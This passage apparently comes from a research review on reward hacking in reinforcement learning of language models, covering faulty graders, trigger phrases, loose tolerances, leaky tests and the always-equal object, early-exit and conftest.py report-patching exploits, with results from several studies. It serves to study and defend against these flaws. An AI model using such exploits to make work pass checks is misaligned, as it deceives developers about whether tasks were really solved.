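Here *S*ₜ is the set of outputs that contain the trigger *t*, and *A*\* is the advantage each would receive from a perfect grader. A positive value means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. The team then used three-word phrases as triggers, with one training run for each. Four of them show the pattern:

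| Phrase | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that usually accompanied correct work led to a plateau, because the model earned full reward whether or not its answer was right, so the reward did little to improve its answers. "Reason step by" was common and appeared with worse answers, and the model ended up repeating its prompt. "Let me verify" also appeared with worse answers, but it was rarer, and the model stopped using it before it could do harm.

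A trigger also has to work reliably for models to learn to exploit it. When "python" earned the false reward only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was only slightly delayed. A plausible reason is that a correct answer always passed, so solving the sum earned more reward on average once a model could do it more than half the time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first but began to recover after about 100 steps.

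The model's initial behavior matters too. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that flaw had no effect on it.

#### What training did with a loose tolerance

The 10% tolerance result in the first table is direct evidence of how a loose numeric comparison affects training. By about step 50, the models had learned to get close to the correct answer, so the grader accepted nearly every wrong one. Almost every output then earned the same reward, and progress stalled.

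Ten per cent is much looser than the tolerances in most math graders, but far smaller tolerances also hurt the instruction-tuned model. Its accuracy stayed flat at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the value in ModelScope's grading module, and fell at every larger tolerance tested. The model could already get nearly right answers, so correcting the last digits earned no extra reward. The damage would be smaller on problems with small whole-number answers, where a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ accepts no wrong whole number.

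Training can get worse even when a grader accepts fewer wrong answers. This happened, especially with OLMo, when the grader accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. The one-sided rule probably taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

When the perfect grader replaced the faulty one at every tenth step, training was still delayed, but it no longer plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the perfect grader at every second step. Even then, the models in most cases kept producing the trigger, but they combined it with correct reasoning.

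### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that occur in a real set of tests instead of planting them. Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. One version earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang registered the main analysis in advance.

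After 400 steps, the training reward of the model trained on the original tests was 8.37 points higher than the other version's. On held-out tasks, it scored 0.20 points lower, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher. Both versions had improved, so the small gap doesn't simply reflect a lack of learning.

Part of the extra reward went to wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the generated ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Many of the others had failed because of faults in the generated tests or their inputs.

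As in the worked example, every passing program was a false positive in 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, so false positives received all the positive advantage in those groups. Yet their share of all rewarded programs barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models also showed no growth in this share, although the evidence for one of them was too weak to rule it out.

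Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them to exploit the tests. Untrained models produced most of the same wrong outputs. For the most common persistent error, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong differed from each other, so the model hadn't settled on a single method.

This evidence is limited because the models were small, the tasks were short, and the experiment could not reliably detect a true gap below about 1.5 points. It is also only indirect evidence about weak comparisons, because the fault was mainly in the choice of test inputs.

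### Why the outcomes differed

The most likely explanation is that one error was rewarded on many more problems than the other. "Python" earned a reward on every sum. A wrong program that passed the tests for one MBPP task usually failed the tests for the other 249, so the model had no general habit to learn. Correct programs earned the same reward as false positives, and writing them worked on every task.

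*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) supports this explanation. It trained two copies of a model on logic puzzles that ask for a general rule. One grader checked only whether the proposed rule gave the right labels for the examples, so a model could pass by listing the labels. The other also blocked that shortcut. Under the weaker grader, the reward kept rising while the score on the stricter check stalled. Like "python", listing the labels can work on any puzzle in the set.

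An equality override also works on almost any task, as long as the test uses `==`. But models rarely write one by chance, and a submission that needs one is usually wrong, so its conditional advantage should be negative. The arithmetic results suggest that such a trigger will die out if it is rare and cause a collapse if it is common. How a model learns about the exploit is therefore important.

Hard tasks may change this prediction. In the arithmetic experiments, the models initially answered about 20% of problems correctly, so an honest attempt had a real chance of reward. If nearly every honest program fails, even rare overrides could make up much of what gets rewarded.

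### Training runs where an always-equal object could pass

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models in March 2026. By their account, both studies used coding tasks that a program could pass without solving, in three ways:

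- It could return an always-equal object.
- It could call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the test process with a success code before any assertion runs.
- It could add a `conftest.py` file that changes failed tests to passed ones in the report.

Only the first exploits the comparison. The other two would work even with a perfect one.

Anthropic's researchers introduced the models to the exploits either by describing them in the prompt or by first training the models on synthetic articles, blog posts and papers that mentioned the exploits. They found that models that learned to exploit the tests also misbehaved on unrelated evaluations.

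#### What the open models learned

Golechha and colleagues trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. In the prompted version, they instructed the models not to use the exploits.

| Source of knowledge | Olmo 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Learned to exploit the tests | Learned to exploit the tests |
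| About 70,000 synthetic documents | Learned to exploit the tests | Did not learn |
| Both | Learned to exploit the tests | Learned to exploit the tests |

In the prompted version, this held for most of the training settings tried.

After reading the documents, the models mentioned a specific exploit in 25–30% of their answers to general questions about cheating on tests, up from 0–7%. But without hints, they almost never used one until reinforcement learning began. Exploitation also became more consistent after the team switched to harder problems, which fits the idea that exploits spread when honest attempts rarely pass.

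#### Wider misbehavior

Both studies found that exploiting tests can lead to misbehavior elsewhere, but the effect was less consistent in the open models. The most affected models often failed a test called Frame Colleague, at rates of up to 65% after document training, but failed the other tests much less often. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model showed little increase in misbehavior in the prompted version.

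The studies' findings on the synthetic documents also differ. According to Golechha and colleagues, Anthropic found that the documents alone did not increase misbehavior. In the replication, they increased it in Olmo 32B and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning. Comparing either model with its original untrained version would therefore overstate the effect of the exploits. When the replication compared its models with others that had the same training on tasks without the exploits, Olmo 32B had clearly gotten worse, but the result for the 7B model was less certain.

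Several things could explain the differences. The replication used other models and a different training pipeline. It also dropped two of Anthropic's six evaluations and replaced the judges, because the originals had counted confused or evasive answers from weaker models as misaligned.

Neither result can be attributed to the always-equal object, because Golechha and colleagues give one combined rate for the three exploits and don't separate them when describing Anthropic's study.

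### Studies that counted the exploits separately

Hu and colleagues used the same three exploits with four open models and counted how often each exploit appeared. The always-equal object was never the most common. After training on synthetic documents, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly ended the test process early, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly changed the test report. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B also ended the process early, but it started doing so later and did it less often. When the prompt described all three exploits, ending the process early was the most common.

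One likely reason is that ending the process takes a single line and defeats any assertion, while an override needs a new class and works only on equality tests. Also, once one exploit passes reliably, learning a second adds no reward. The results are therefore better evidence of which exploit training favors when several are available than of how dangerous an equality override is on its own.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on contest problems without telling it about the exploits or showing it the tests. The model began exploiting the weak grader frequently at about step 164. By the end of training, it scored 86% on the weak grader, but its score on the complete tests had fallen from a peak of 49% to 12%.

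At about step 180, the team copied the model and continued training with two of the three exploits blocked. Sixty steps later, the exploit that still worked had taken over:

| Exploit left open | Share of outputs using it |
|---|---|
| Always-equal object | 61% |
| Changed test report | 54% |
| Early exit | 49% |

This is the clearest evidence that training can make a model use equality overrides routinely. It doesn't show how quickly a model would discover them from scratch, because the copied model was already exploiting the tests in about 40% of its outputs.

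The model's stated reasoning changed along with its behavior. On one sorting task, it first used Python's `sorted()`. At step 40 it returned an object that always compares equal, reasoning that this ensured equality with the target. By step 140 it acknowledged that the object did not sort anything but would still pass the tests.

Fixing the grader to use the complete tests cut exploitation from 40% of outputs to 3% but did not fully undo the learning. When Beigi and colleagues restored the weak grader after 80 steps, exploitation reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with about 164 the first time. If a developer repairs a comparison partway through training, the old exploit is therefore likely to return quickly if a later task has the same flaw.

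#### Does a model have to be told?

The two studies disagree. Beigi and colleagues found exploitation in models that had been given no description of the tricks. In Hu and colleagues' control runs, models trained without the synthetic documents rarely passed even the weak grader. Hu and colleagues used only hard problems, gave no partial credit for passing some tests, and, in their main runs, removed text that mentioned the exploits from the instruction data. Any of these choices could have made models less likely to discover an exploit in the first place, but no experiment has tested them separately.

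Very few examples of an exploit may be enough for a model to start using it during later reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on about 15,600 sample solutions, of which 1.2%, or fewer than 200, exploited the tests. Gupta and Joshi report that two of the six models trained on those samples began exploiting the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other four did so little or not at all. The exploits in the samples overwrote the tests, but solutions that override equality could plausibly have the same effect.

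### How easily a model could find each weakness

These results suggest asking whether the model already produces outputs that exploit a weak comparison, and on how many tasks the same behavior would earn reward. The table lists the weaknesses roughly from easiest to hardest to find. This order is an inference, even for weaknesses that have been tested in training experiments, because no study has compared them all.

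| Weakness | How a model could come upon it | Where it pays | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges that accept empty answers | By stopping after a usual opening phrase | Almost every task | Seen in training |
| Matching that accepts lists of candidates | By naming alternatives when unsure | Most short-answer questions | Seen in training |
| Loose numeric tolerance | By making small arithmetic errors | Decimals and large numbers | Seen in training with planted errors |
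| Ignored order in lists and tables | By forgetting to sort | Sorting and ranking tasks | Inference |
| Answers that restate the question | By copying an expression from the prompt | Problems the grader's software can solve | Inference |
| Equality overrides | By recalling a known programming trick | Almost every task tested with `==` | Seen in training |
| Clean-up that merges different answers | By making one particular mistake in an almost correct answer | A few answers at a time | Inference |

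A weakness that is easy to find isn't necessarily the most harmful. A model will often leave out a sort, which saves little effort and helps it only on tasks that ask for an order. Although it will rarely write an equality override by chance, a single success teaches it a method that works on almost every task.

Clean-up collisions resemble Zhang's leaky tests because each one usually rewards a particular wrong answer to a particular question. A model that drops the minus sign from −5 gains nothing when the next answer is 12. The exceptions are rules that a model can exploit with the same habit on many questions. For example, the code that keeps only the first expression between dollar signs accepts a list of candidate answers if the first one is right.

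Developers can look for the common weaknesses before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and compared the original tests with the generated ones. Largely the same tasks leaked in this check as in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

The same check would probably miss an equality override. It samples 4,000 programs across 250 tasks, so an exploit that the model writes once in 100,000 outputs has only about a 4% chance of appearing. Developers have to test for rare exploits by submitting them to the grader themselves.
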